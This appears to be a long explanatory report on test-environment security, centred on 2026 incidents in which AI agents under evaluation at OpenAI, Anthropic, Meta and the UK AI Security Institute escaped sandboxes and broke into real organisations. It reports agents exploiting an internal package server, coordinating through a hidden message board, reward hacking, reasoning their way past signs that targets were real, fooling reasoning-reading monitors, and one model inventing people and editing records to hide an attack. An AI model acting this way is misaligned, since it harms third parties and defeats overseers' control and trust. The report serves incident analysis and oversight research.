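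These reports do not give the number of test applications that can still read staff email, which would be more useful. The closest figure is for what Microsoft calls cross-boundary credential isolation, which concerns credentials that would let an intruder move from one tenant to another. It rose from about 94 per cent in April 2025 to 98.7 per cent in July 2026, which cut the shortfall to roughly a fifth of its earlier size. Microsoft has also created a separate group of tenants, with strict access controls, for testing, development and demonstrations.

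By July 2026, default settings stopped 83 per cent of Microsoft's build pipelines from fetching packages from unapproved sources, but about one in six still lacked this protection against an attack like TanStack's. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three of the programme's objectives have reached their target, three are close and twelve have made significant progress.

Microsoft would have to publish evidence closer to Cloudflare's logs to show that the clean-up prevented breaches. For example, it could report how often intruders tried and failed to cross between tenants before and after the changes.

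### What the standards require

Companies that handle payment cards face the strictest general rules on test systems. The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) requires them to separate pre-production environments from production and to enforce the separation with access controls. An assessor must inspect the network and access settings as well as the written policy. This inspection is a much better check than confirming that each production system has a test counterpart.

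The standard also bans live card numbers from pre-production environments, unless those environments get the same protection as the systems that hold customers' card data. An expired card's number is not automatically safe to use, because banks often reissue the same number with a new date. Companies must also remove test accounts and test data before a system goes into production, because these could help an intruder.

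For a password with no second factor, one option in the standard is to change it every 90 days. This rule covers people's accounts rather than programs, but the Cloudflare breach shows that 90 days can be too long, since the intruder began using the stolen credentials after less than a month.

NIST tells organisations to protect development and test environments in proportion to the risk, and to keep a separate approved configuration for them because they need more flexibility than live systems. ISO/IEC 27001, the international standard for managing information security, has one control on separating development, test and production environments and another on protecting test information. The IRS, the US tax agency, is stricter than NIST about live data. It says agencies that receive federal tax information should generally avoid using it in tests, and need specific authorisation if they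 do.

These rules agree closely, which makes it more likely that they are sensible, but they have no effect on a server that nobody checks. US federal agencies already had to follow NIST's controls in 2014, yet HealthCare.gov's test server was on the internet with a default password. The FCC's requirements for T-Mobile may have more effect because they apply to one company, for a fixed period, under a settlement.

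### Why three layers can be weaker than they look

An intruder can get past any one of these controls, so companies use several. Suppose the lamp shop puts three between its staging server and the customer table: a firewall, a production key that staging does not have, and a database password. If each one fails to stop an intruder 1 time in 20, and the failures are independent, all three fail 1 time in 8,000 (1/20 × 1/20 × 1/20).

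The three controls may not be independent. One programmer's account might control the firewall, the keys and the database password, so an intruder who takes over that account can disable all three. Suppose this happens in 1 break-in out of 100. In the other 99, the chance that all three fail is still 1 in 8,000. The overall chance of complete failure is then 1/100 + (99/100 × 1/8,000), or about 1 in 99, which is about 80 times what it would be if the controls were independent.

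Adding a fourth layer that the same account controls barely helps. Even if that layer also fails only 1 time in 20, the overall chance of a breach falls from about 1 in 99 to 1 in 100. Keeping three layers and halving the chance that an intruder takes over the account lowers it to about 1 in 195.

The probabilities are invented, but shared faults are common in real breaches. LiteLLM required a review before each release, but the attacker in October 2026 had stolen tokens that could both submit a change and approve it. At Cloudflare, the same mistaken belief left four credentials in use. In São Paulo, however, the intruder did not get in even though one access rule failed, so at least one other barrier did not depend on that rule.

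Physical distance does little to remove this kind of fault. NIST advises organisations to keep backups far enough from the main site that the same threat is less likely to hit both, but notes that distance matters less for hostile attacks. If both sites share an administrator password, an intruder who has it can reach the backup however far away it is.

The arithmetic also relies on failures being random, but a badly configured firewall lets intruders through every time until someone fixes it. The lamp shop can therefore gain more from regularly testing whether staging can reach production than from adding another layer. It can also reduce the risk of a shared fault at almost no cost by giving one programmer control of the firewall and the other control of the keys.

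## How did OpenAI's test environment become the source of an attack?

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI models that OpenAI was testing broke into production systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had put the models in sandboxes without direct internet access. Its staff had three warnings in the seven weeks before the attack, but the company did not learn until 20 July that its own test was responsible.

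The models ran as *agents*. An agent is a running copy of a model that has tools, such as a command line, and keeps choosing actions until it finishes its task or reaches a limit. One evaluation can start thousands of agents, and OpenAI meant each to work alone.

### How the test environment worked

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find a flaw in a program and exploit it. OpenAI runs such tests before releasing a model to decide which safeguards it will need. In its first public statement about the attack, OpenAI (2026) called the environment "highly isolated". The internal service that fetched software packages for the agents was a copy of JFrog's Artifactory.

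The isolation depended heavily on Artifactory because, like a backup server, it had connections on both sides of the barrier.

Many workloads also used the same credential to log in to Artifactory. The shared credential let agents leave files for other agents without exploiting any flaw, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. An agent that only downloads packages doesn't need that ability. Sharing a credential also makes it harder to tell which run did what, and staff can't cancel it for one run without cutting off the rest.

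OpenAI had deliberately switched off its production *classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. A lab that blocks a model's attacks learns little about whether they would have worked. But the agents also ran without two other production safeguards: the instructions that tell a model to stay within bounds and a second model that reviews risky actions. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI ran its models with the instructions and tools from Codex, its coding product, and their tendency to break into systems outside the task fell to less than 1 per cent of its earlier level. OpenAI doesn't report whether the models' test scores also fell, so it is unclear how much of this protection it could have kept while still measuring their full ability.

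Two models took part in the attack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers were already using with more safeguards. The other did most of the damage. It was a research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent and never planned to release.

### Three warnings before the attack

The trouble began during ordinary training, with tasks that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. On 8 May, an agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it could not reach them. It tried to get out through Artifactory and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent needed a missing database file and wrote a note in Artifactory: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" The next day, other agents found such notes and added their own, using Artifactory as a message board.

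By 26 May, agents were reaching the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the board. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents accessing the internet without permission. In its technical report, OpenAI does not name the team or say whom the team told. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, writes that the company knew in late May that its models were exploiting a flaw to get online. The technical report supports a narrower claim, that one team saw the forbidden access, and leaves unclear whether that team knew how the agents had got out.

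OpenAI started training the persistent research model on 11 June, according to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which summarises a talk OpenAI gave at the Black Hat security conference. The new model also had access to Artifactory and to the messages that earlier agents had left there.

The next warning came on 27 June, when a monitoring tool reported that something in the research environment was checking many machines for open connections. Responders traced this to an ExploitGym run whose agents were using Artifactory to post messages to each other and to get into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

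OpenAI has not published their reasons. ExploitGym asks models to attack software, so the staff may have taken signs of an attack as signs that the test was working. Vaughan's normalisation of deviance would apply only if the same people had already let earlier warnings pass, and it is unclear whether the staff on call in June had heard about the events of May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI "missed and failed to act on" the signs. However, the on-call staff noticed this sign, investigated it and found out what the agents were doing.

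Late on 4 July, the agents' activity overloaded Artifactory and it stopped working. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised user account and other changes showing that someone had gained administrator control. OpenAI took the service offline and cancelled the agents' credentials. Over the next day, it rebuilt Artifactory, stopped giving new workloads the shared credential and blocked the flaw that had allowed the takeover. It also reported the flaw to JFrog.

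OpenAI resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July. Agents reached the public internet again at 00:06 UTC on 8 July, which was still the afternoon of 7 July in San Francisco.

The repairs had some effect. Three attempts to reach outside addresses had failed on 6 July, and on 9 July the outbound network controls stopped an agent from connecting directly. That agent then got out through Artifactory, using another flaw that neither OpenAI nor JFrog knew about.

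The repairs also did not stop the agents from communicating, and on 8 July the agents set up a new message board inside the rebuilt service. Responders had identified the old board on 27 June, but OpenAI writes that the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about it, or how much the agents' communication mattered, when they dealt with the takeover.

### Three days at Hugging Face

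On 8 July, OpenAI started a set of ExploitGym experiments with tens of thousands of agents. About 1,200 of them used the new message board over the following days and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. These counts come from *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

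On 10 July, an agent found 14 working credentials belonging to Hugging Face users in a public dataset and posted them on the board. Early the next morning, agents obtained credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, and that afternoon they began running their own commands there. In less than 13 hours, they went from controlling part of one machine to having administrator-level access in several of the company's clusters.

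By 13 July, the agents had run commands on 41 production *workers*, which process the datasets users upload, and had taken full control of at least one production machine. They had also downloaded four private code repositories and collected credentials for Hugging Face's internal network, cloud services and staff messaging. One agent changed a private repository and proposed adding the change to the company's software, but the proposal was closed and the change was never released.

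In an update to its first statement, OpenAI said the agents had used four accounts on four services run by other organisations. The agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only read from the remaining two. The relay was an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud computing company. Modal confirmed that its own platform was not compromised.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a monitoring system that uses language models to pick out important alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an autonomous AI system carried out the attack and that the company did not know which model the system used. By then, the company had closed the entry points, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and reported the attack to law enforcement. It had found no changes to public models or datasets, and its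 published software was clean.

The intrusion spread during a weekend, and the company said it had since improved its alerts so that a serious one would reach a responder within minutes on any day. This suggests its weekend response had been too slow.

Hugging Face also had trouble investigating, because the commercial AI models its staff first tried refused to analyse the more than 17,000 recorded events. The models' safeguards could not distinguish a defender studying an attack from someone planning one. The attackers' models were running with those kinds of safeguards turned off. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a model anyone can download, and ran it on their own machines.

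According to SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a course on testing AI systems, Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure during the cleanup. The agents had left pieces of the benchmark's code on its machines, and staff could not tell this code from real malware.

### How OpenAI found out

On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Neither company seems to have known yet that OpenAI's agents were responsible.

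OpenAI connected the attack on Hugging Face to its own test environment because agents attacked OpenAI too. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, its monitoring tool reported unusual activity involving accounts belonging to Artifactory. Responders linked the activity to ExploitGym, which was still running six days after the Hugging Face attack ended. OpenAI says this activity was separate from the chain of events that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

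Responders began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five hours after that alert. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool itself, and gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. Agents running a different unreleased model also found signing material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to regain administrator rights there. OpenAI reports no effect on customer data or its products.

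While cleaning up on 20 July, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had stored elsewhere, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to an attack on its own systems. It had also found the address of OpenAI's Artifactory service during its investigation. The two companies then realised that they had been investigating the same agents.

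OpenAI announced this on 21 July and said that its security team had discovered the activity internally, which is true of the activity on 19 July. But OpenAI's monitoring did not lead it to the intrusion at Hugging Face while the intrusion was happening, and Hugging Face had stopped it without OpenAI's help. If the agents had left OpenAI's systems alone on 19 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to learn what they had done.

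OpenAI blocked ExploitGym completely on 20 July and cut off the environment's outbound access. Over the following days, it shut down the runs that used the research model and closely related models. It found and stopped one last version on 29 July.

OpenAI had already disclosed another escape on 20 July, when it said it had paused an unreleased model that got out of a sandbox and posted to GitHub, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

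### Unsolved tasks and an imaginary check

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and its creators had warned that some might be impossible. OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of them, or 22 per cent. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore more than 40 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one.

This is strong evidence that agents turned to the board when they were stuck, but not that all 198 tasks are impossible, since a better model might solve some of them. Reasoning time may also explain part of the pattern. An agent with an unsolved task has more cause to keep going, and OpenAI found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer it let them reason. In its summary, OpenAI calls these tasks "difficult tasks without a safe exit". Training had also sometimes rewarded models for probing their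 surroundings when the normal tools failed.

Sources disagree more about why the agents attacked Hugging Face. Hugging Face's technical timeline, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), describes the intrusion as an attempt to steal the test's solutions. OpenAI also describes it as a search for solutions, and as an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well on a task in a way its designers did not intend.

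Wijk and colleagues agree that the agents were cheating but describe a different aim. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the codes that ExploitGym accepts as proof of success. They did not submit them because they wrongly assumed that the scoring system would check the record of their actions and reject a code obtained by cheating. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for records of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scoring worked.

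This account of the motive is probably the best of the three, because Wijk and colleagues read what the agents wrote while deciding what to do, whereas Hugging Face had to infer it mostly from the agents' commands and the files they took. The agents did take private files from a related benchmark, but that fits either motive.

If Wijk and colleagues are right, moving the solutions somewhere safer would not have prevented the attack. The agents could already produce the codes they needed, and the tasks were still impossible to solve honestly.

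### How the two companies' accounts compare

The companies agree on the main events, and most of the apparent differences between their accounts come from the evidence each had. Hugging Face recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions, dating from 9 to 13 July, from an outside machine that the agents had used as a base. It described the attacker as "an autonomous AI agent", while OpenAI's records led investigators to about 700 agents. The four and a half days of recovered activity include preparation outside Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's timeline, quoted in *Hugging Face Publishes a Technical Writeup of the OpenAI Autonomous Exploit*, the agents spent about two and a half days inside, which matches OpenAI's dates.

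The accounts also broadly agree about customers' data. On 16 July, Hugging Face was still checking whether the agents had reached any customer data. It later reported in a timeline that they had opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with ExploitGym or the related benchmark, and had read some technical records of searches. SANS cites Hugging Face as saying that the agents took no user data, but that is too strong if those datasets count as user data. OpenAI confirms that agents copied private files and some rows from private datasets.

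Hugging Face was quicker than OpenAI to explain itself. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that on 25 July Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, publicly asked OpenAI for "radical transparency" and $100 million worth of computing to build defences. Three days later, Hugging Face published 23 pages of technical detail, while OpenAI added a short update to its statement. Forlini (2026) contrasted the two responses in the headline *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI had first called the research model "pre-release", but corrected this in the update, explaining that it had never intended to release the model.

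OpenAI's 38-page technical report came a month later and is much more candid. It includes the May sighting and the June decision, neither of which makes OpenAI look good. Hugging Face could not have known about either.

For the same reason, almost everything known about those decisions comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, received more than a thousand complete records of agents' work and took no payment. But they focused on 7 to 13 July, and OpenAI's handling of the incident was outside their scope. They also did not check OpenAI's report. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their own report, although they say they noted any removal that was important to their conclusions. CrowdStrike helped OpenAI confirm its main findings, but OpenAI had hired it as an adviser.

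### What OpenAI could have known at the time

The warnings look clearer now because OpenAI has since reconstructed what the agents were doing.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI's staff knew then | What OpenAI established later |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One team had seen an agent using the message board, and agents on the internet without permission | Agents had also used strangers' Hugging Face credentials, which were exposed online |
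| 27 June | Responders knew that ExploitGym agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to reach other systems | Agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory the day before |
| 5 to 7 July | Responders had found the takeover of Artifactory and fixed the flaw behind it | Agents had held that control for nine days, and another unknown flaw remained |
| 16 and 17 July | An unidentified AI system had attacked Hugging Face | The attackers were OpenAI's own agents |

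OpenAI has found no evidence connecting the use of Hugging Face accounts in May to the July attack. The May activity shows, however, that agents were already using other people's accounts without permission two months before the attack.

OpenAI says that, with hindsight, some of the early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Constantin's headline goes further and says they could have prevented the breach. Stopping the run on 27 June would probably not have been enough, because when OpenAI took Artifactory offline a week later, agents were back on the internet within a day of the restart. To prevent the attack, OpenAI would have had to keep the tests off until it had changed the environment.

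OpenAI also says its current monitoring, in which software reads the models' written reasoning, would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, because the agents wrote openly about cheating. But OpenAI expanded this monitoring after studying the attack, so the claim is weaker evidence that the monitoring works than an alert at the time would have been.

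The June decision is hard to judge without knowing the staff's reasons. The staff knew that agents were using Artifactory to get into other parts of the network, which should have worried them even in a hacking test. They did not know that the agents controlled Artifactory, and they may not have known that other agents had reached the internet in May.

The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend, even on what OpenAI knew then. Agents had just taken over the service that stood between them and the internet, using a flaw its maker hadn't known about, and it was reasonable to expect that they might find another. OpenAI had rebuilt the service, removed the shared credential and blocked the flaw, which would be a thorough response to most break-ins. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, published in September, says that the company at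 first understood even the later attack "primarily as a security issue". But a human intruder would have had to find a way back in after those repairs, whereas OpenAI connected the agents to the rebuilt service when it restarted the tests.

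## What happened when a test environment was wrongly believed to be offline?

Models under test at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reached the internet through a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to exploit flaws in Artifactory. Anthropic didn't know about the connection until OpenAI's announcement on 21 July 2026 prompted it to check its own tests. It began searching its records on 23 July, stopped all its hacking tests that day, and by the next day had found three break-ins at outside organisations.

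Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have got online. In six of them, Claude had broken into real production systems at three organisations, and four of those six runs hit the same one. Anthropic reached two of the organisations before publishing, and neither had noticed anything.

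All six runs were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which a model receives a fictional scenario and has to break into a machine to find hidden information, the flag. Irregular, a security company that tests models for several AI labs, built the exercises. The instructions told Claude it was in a simulation with no internet access, but did not specify which systems it was allowed to attack. As in OpenAI's tests, the safeguards that normally block hacking were off, although the models still had their usual safety training.

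### Three break-ins in six runs

The four runs that hit the same organisation involved Claude Opus 4.7. The model couldn't find the flag on its assigned target, so it looked for anything else that belonged to the fictional company. It found the website of a real company with almost the same name, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the run that Anthropic studied most closely, it also downloaded users' records and deleted an account.

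In another run, Claude Mythos 5 read a document telling the fictional company's new developers to install a Python package that did not exist. The model published a malicious package under that name on the PyPI registry, expecting the fictional company's systems to install it. The package was online for less than an hour, but 15 real systems downloaded and ran it. Anthropic believes all of them belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them for malware. One company's system leaked its credentials, and Claude used them to get into that company's database. The company had no connection with the exercise, and Claude had not known it existed.

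The remaining run involved an unreleased research model. Its target machine was set to shut down after 24 hours and did so while the model was still working. The model then searched for the target elsewhere, scanned about 9,000 other machines and broke into one company's systems.

The breaches did not take much skill. Anthropic reports that the models relied on basic weaknesses such as poor passwords and pages that anyone could open.

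### How the models responded to signs that the targets were real

Opus 4.7 recognised in all four runs that it was attacking a real system, and continued. In two of them it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. Mythos 5 noted early on that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", then persuaded itself that the internet was simulated, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026, which it took as proof that they were staged. The research model also believed for a long time that it was in a simulation, but stopped when it recognised a real company.

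In July, Anthropic judged the incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure than a model alignment failure". A harness is the software that runs a model through a test, and an alignment failure is when the model itself behaves in ways its makers don't want. Anthropic argued that the models had been wrong about their situation, arguably for good reason, because it had told them they were offline. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped.

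Anthropic withdrew much of this in a longer assessment published in September. Its researchers had restarted models from chosen points in the runs, with some of the evidence changed, to see whether the models would act differently.

The results for Mythos 5 are hard to explain as an honest mistake. When separate copies of the model were shown the outputs from its run one at a time, they judged 79 per cent of the outputs to be signs of a real system, but during the run the model clearly drew that conclusion in only about 1 per cent of its actions. Stronger evidence that the internet was real made it more likely to mention the possibility, but no less likely to go ahead. It gave up its original route to publishing the package only when the output included an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to publish the package in 22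 per cent of the replays.

Opus 4.7 already accepted that its target was real, so further evidence made almost no difference. It acted against the website in 69 per cent of unmodified replays and 67 per cent of replays with a record showing that the business was years old. A notice forbidding access cut this to 23 per cent, and in nearly all of those cases the model only read pages or data. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. Permission seems to have affected the model's behaviour, although the model had hardly ever considered whether it had permission.

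The research model's decision to stop was the most encouraging part of the July account, but it may have been luck. In replays starting from the moment it saw the company's name, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. If it had an independent 5.5 per cent chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have an even chance of stopping within about 120 actions, but if its decisions were closely linked, it might never stop. When the researchers gave it a command for abandoning a broken task without penalty, however, it used it every time, within four turns of finding that its target had gone.

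Anthropic now attributes the incidents partly to biased reasoning, in which a model reads evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and partly to recklessness. It also says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions about what Claude believed from what Claude wrote. It still thinks none of the incidents would have happened if the environment had been offline. These explanations are compatible. The open connection made the attacks possible, but it did not make the models continue when they had good reason to stop.

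The September account is more convincing than the July one because it rests on experiments and makes Anthropic look worse. But the replays only imitate the original environment, and other AI models graded many of the results. METR, whose researchers had examined OpenAI's incident, has agreed with Anthropic to investigate independently.

One training decision probably contributed. Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one with tasks that reward a model for accepting that it can't succeed and one without, and released the one without. Employees found that version much more usable, and there was weak evidence that the extra training made the model lazy. Anthropic now calls omitting that training a mistake. In a simulated exercise whose only solution was out of bounds, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82 per cent of runs. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so in 31 and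 33 per cent. All these rates are probably inflated, because the automated tester was trying to provoke bad behaviour.

### Who was supposed to close the connection?

Anthropic blames the open connection on "a misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner" and says neither company knew about it. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, published in August, also describes the access as unintentional. Irregular promises to work with customers on clearer records of each exercise's setup and assumptions.

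Neither company has explained exactly what it expected of the other. Each probably assumed the other had isolated the environment from the internet, or had at least checked that it was isolated. Anthropic told its models they were offline without carefully testing every route to the internet, but the environment Irregular supplied had internet access.

The misunderstanding was easy to make because some of Irregular's exercises need internet access. Real attackers use the internet, so an exercise without it can be unrealistic. A customer therefore could not assume an exercise was offline just because Irregular had built it.

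A quick test might not have revealed the internet access. In the Opus 4.7 incident, the model's container had a direct connection, but the research model got online through the machines it was meant to attack. Someone who tried to open a public website from the research model's own machine might have concluded that the exercise was offline.

Irregular's account focuses on the name clash. Its engineers normally check that a fictional company's name doesn't belong to a real one, but this time they missed a little-known website. Irregular says that all the public disclosures concern the same underlying issue, which came from a single scenario, and that the incidents are "not materially separate". But in Anthropic's account, each incident had a different scenario. The name clash explains only the attack by Opus 4.7, while the open connection was common to all the incidents.

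Outside experts were unimpressed by Irregular's explanation. In The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, notes that Irregular seems to give three reasons for the clash: human oversight, the obscurity of the website, and the fact that new websites can appear after an exercise is written. Irregular plans to recheck names before each run, but Woodward argues that this would directly address only the last problem. Irregular also did not give the total number of incidents.

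Anthropic also missed the problem in its own security work. In April 2026 it had begun a company-wide drive to strengthen security, moving about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and setting its computing clusters to block all outbound traffic by default. But Anthropic acknowledges in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the drive missed evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". For those, the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment.

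That omission is understandable if the aim is to protect a company's own secrets. Irregular's exercises contained only fictional data and had no access to Anthropic's sensitive systems or customer data. But Anthropic has since written that a capable agent can be a serious threat even in an environment with no sensitive information.

### The same environment at OpenAI and Meta

Irregular's other customers had the same problem. On 29 July, Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet during Irregular's exercises, according to OpenAI (2026). These models had also been told that they were offline. One attacked a real website with the same name as a fictional target, and later used credentials it had found to operate the site.

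Meta's case became public on 5 August. Mann reported in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into a company and changed its internal systems. Meta blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. According to Cyber Daily, Irregular told Reuters that this was the "exact same evaluation-environment issue" Anthropic had disclosed. In a statement reproduced in Deepto News' *Meta AI model is latest to hack into another firm*, Meta said it had learned of the attack from Irregular and promised a full account once it had all the facts.

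Models from rival labs may therefore have attacked the same small company. Irregular says that the name clash affected "a few" of its customers. Inside the real company's system, Opus 4.7 found user accounts with names such as "ctf@example.com". Anthropic suspects that other AI models created them, although they could have come from Anthropic's other runs.

Two days after Meta's disclosure, US senator Lisa Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to ask whether Meta's staff had watched the tests as they ran, whether the task was solvable, and who could approve testing with weaker safeguards. She described the labs' incidents collectively as successful efforts by models to gain internet access. That is accurate for what OpenAI's agents did to Artifactory, but Irregular's environment was already online.

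### How much would a lab have to read?

Irregular says such incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 of its advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps. They were hard to spot because the record of a hacking exercise is full of attacks anyway. Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but it mostly reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards, using automated tools. It hasn't said how large the sample was.

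If a reviewer samples 1 per cent of the 141,006 runs at random, the chance of missing all six bad runs is 0.99⁶, or about 94 per cent. The reviewer therefore has about a 6 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. Raising that chance to 95 per cent would require sampling about 39 per cent of the runs, or roughly 55,000 transcripts, since (1 − 0.39)⁶ is about 0.05.

| Share of runs in the sample | Transcripts to read | Chance of including at least one of the six runs | Chance of including all three incidents |
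|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,410 | 6% | Less than 0.001% |
| 10% | 14,100 | 47% | 0.3% |
| 25% | 35,300 | 82% | 4% |
| 39% | 55,000 | 95% | 13% |
| 50% | 70,500 | 98% | 23% |

Missing some incidents would be less serious than missing them all, because finding one bad run should lead the lab to search the rest. But the reviewer also has to recognise a bad run when reading it. If the reviewer did so only half the time, the 39 per cent sample would have about a 73 per cent chance of revealing the problem.

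An automated reviewer can read far more, but a model's own reasoning may mislead it. When Anthropic tested one of its monitors on the Mythos 5 run, the monitor flagged only about 1 per cent of the model's actions because the model kept writing that the internet was simulated. Without that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. OpenAI's newer monitoring also reads models' written reasoning, so Mythos 5 might have been harder for it to monitor than OpenAI's own agents.

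Anthropic found the three incidents in about a day by searching for signs of internet access, which is much more efficient than random sampling. Legal IT Insider's *When AI crosses the line* points out that nobody did this work until another company's failure made it necessary.

Anthropic's search still missed an incident. The company had used an AI agent to find the runs in which Claude could have got online, and the agent overlooked a set of transcripts. Staff discovered the gap in August while collecting material for METR. One of the missing transcripts recorded a fourth break-in, from January 2026, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. That transcript was not among the 141,006, so reading all of them would not have revealed the break-in.

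The January run went wrong when the model accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task, but a fault in Anthropic's harness stopped the command from working. It tried to give up seven more times. Between attempts, it found an outside organisation's machine, gained administrator access with a password from a file, and read one person's private information. Anthropic is less worried by this model's behaviour than by that of the other three, since it had tried to stop. Anthropic's software and Irregular's environment were both partly at fault.

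Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and tests unrelated to hacking. A first scan for traces of internet access, such as public web addresses, picked out 9.2 million transcripts for Claude to review. Claude found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

### When the internet access was deliberate

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, had a similar incident even though it knew its agents were online. It had given them internet access so that they could download tools and work as a human attacker would. In late July, it ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs it found 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the exercise (UK AI Security Institute, 2026).

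Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of the 19, spread over nine of its 43 runs. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for the other two, both in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public open-source project. It invented several people to press the project's maintainer to approve the change, and when someone publicly challenged it, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm but said harm was narrowly avoided in several cases.

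This behaviour was worse in one respect than anything Anthropic found in Irregular's exercises, because these agents tried to hide what they had done and Claude never did. It is also harder to explain by a false belief that they were offline, since nobody had told them so. The institute still can't say when the agents understood that their actions were real.

According to OpenAI, the instructions identified the simulated networks the agents could attack and named several systems that were off limits. The instructions did not explain how the agents could use the internet. In some runs, an error in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task within the rules. That error can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in runs where they had what they needed.

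The institute itself found the problem on 28 July, three days after the unauthorised activity began. Its general security monitoring detected data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. Staff stopped every run within an hour of the alert. They had no monitoring designed to follow the exercise as it ran, and an agent using an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

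The institute had judged open internet access an acceptable risk with earlier models, and it says it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved. This resembles Vaughan's normalisation of deviance, except that NASA flew much the same boosters each time, while the institute applied an old decision to much more capable models.

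## How far do the older breaches resemble those at AI labs?

Much of what went wrong at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 resembles what went wrong in the LastPass and T-Mobile breaches. One credential gave access to too much, and people who received warnings did not act on them. The attackers and victims were less similar, because the labs started the attackers themselves and most of the victims had no connection to the labs.

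| Condition | Older breaches | AI labs in 2026 | Does the likeness hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared credentials | One master password opened a LastPass engineer's work and personal accounts | Many OpenAI workloads logged in to Artifactory with one credential | Yes for OpenAI. Anthropic's models needed no shared credential to get online |
| Old interfaces left running | Microsoft's old test application kept its rights over staff email | Artifactory still had an old feature for renewing login tokens, which agents exploited | Partly. Microsoft could have found its application in its own records, but nobody knew of the Artifactory flaw |
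| Weak monitoring | Microsoft took six or seven weeks to notice the intruders | OpenAI took a week to connect its test with the attack on Hugging Face; Anthropic found a January break-in only in August | Yes, although attacks are harder to spot in a hacking test |
| Discounted alerts | Patreon knew about its open debugging tool before the break-in | OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue after the June alert | Mostly. Patreon was working on a fix, and OpenAI has not given its staff's reasons |
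| Unclear ownership between firms | Alerts about LastPass's backups went to staff at a sister company | Neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew that the exercises were online | Yes |
| Real assets within reach | The company's own customer data and email | Mainly other organisations' systems, over the internet | Only partly. Agents also read OpenAI's own secrets, but outsiders suffered most of the known harm |

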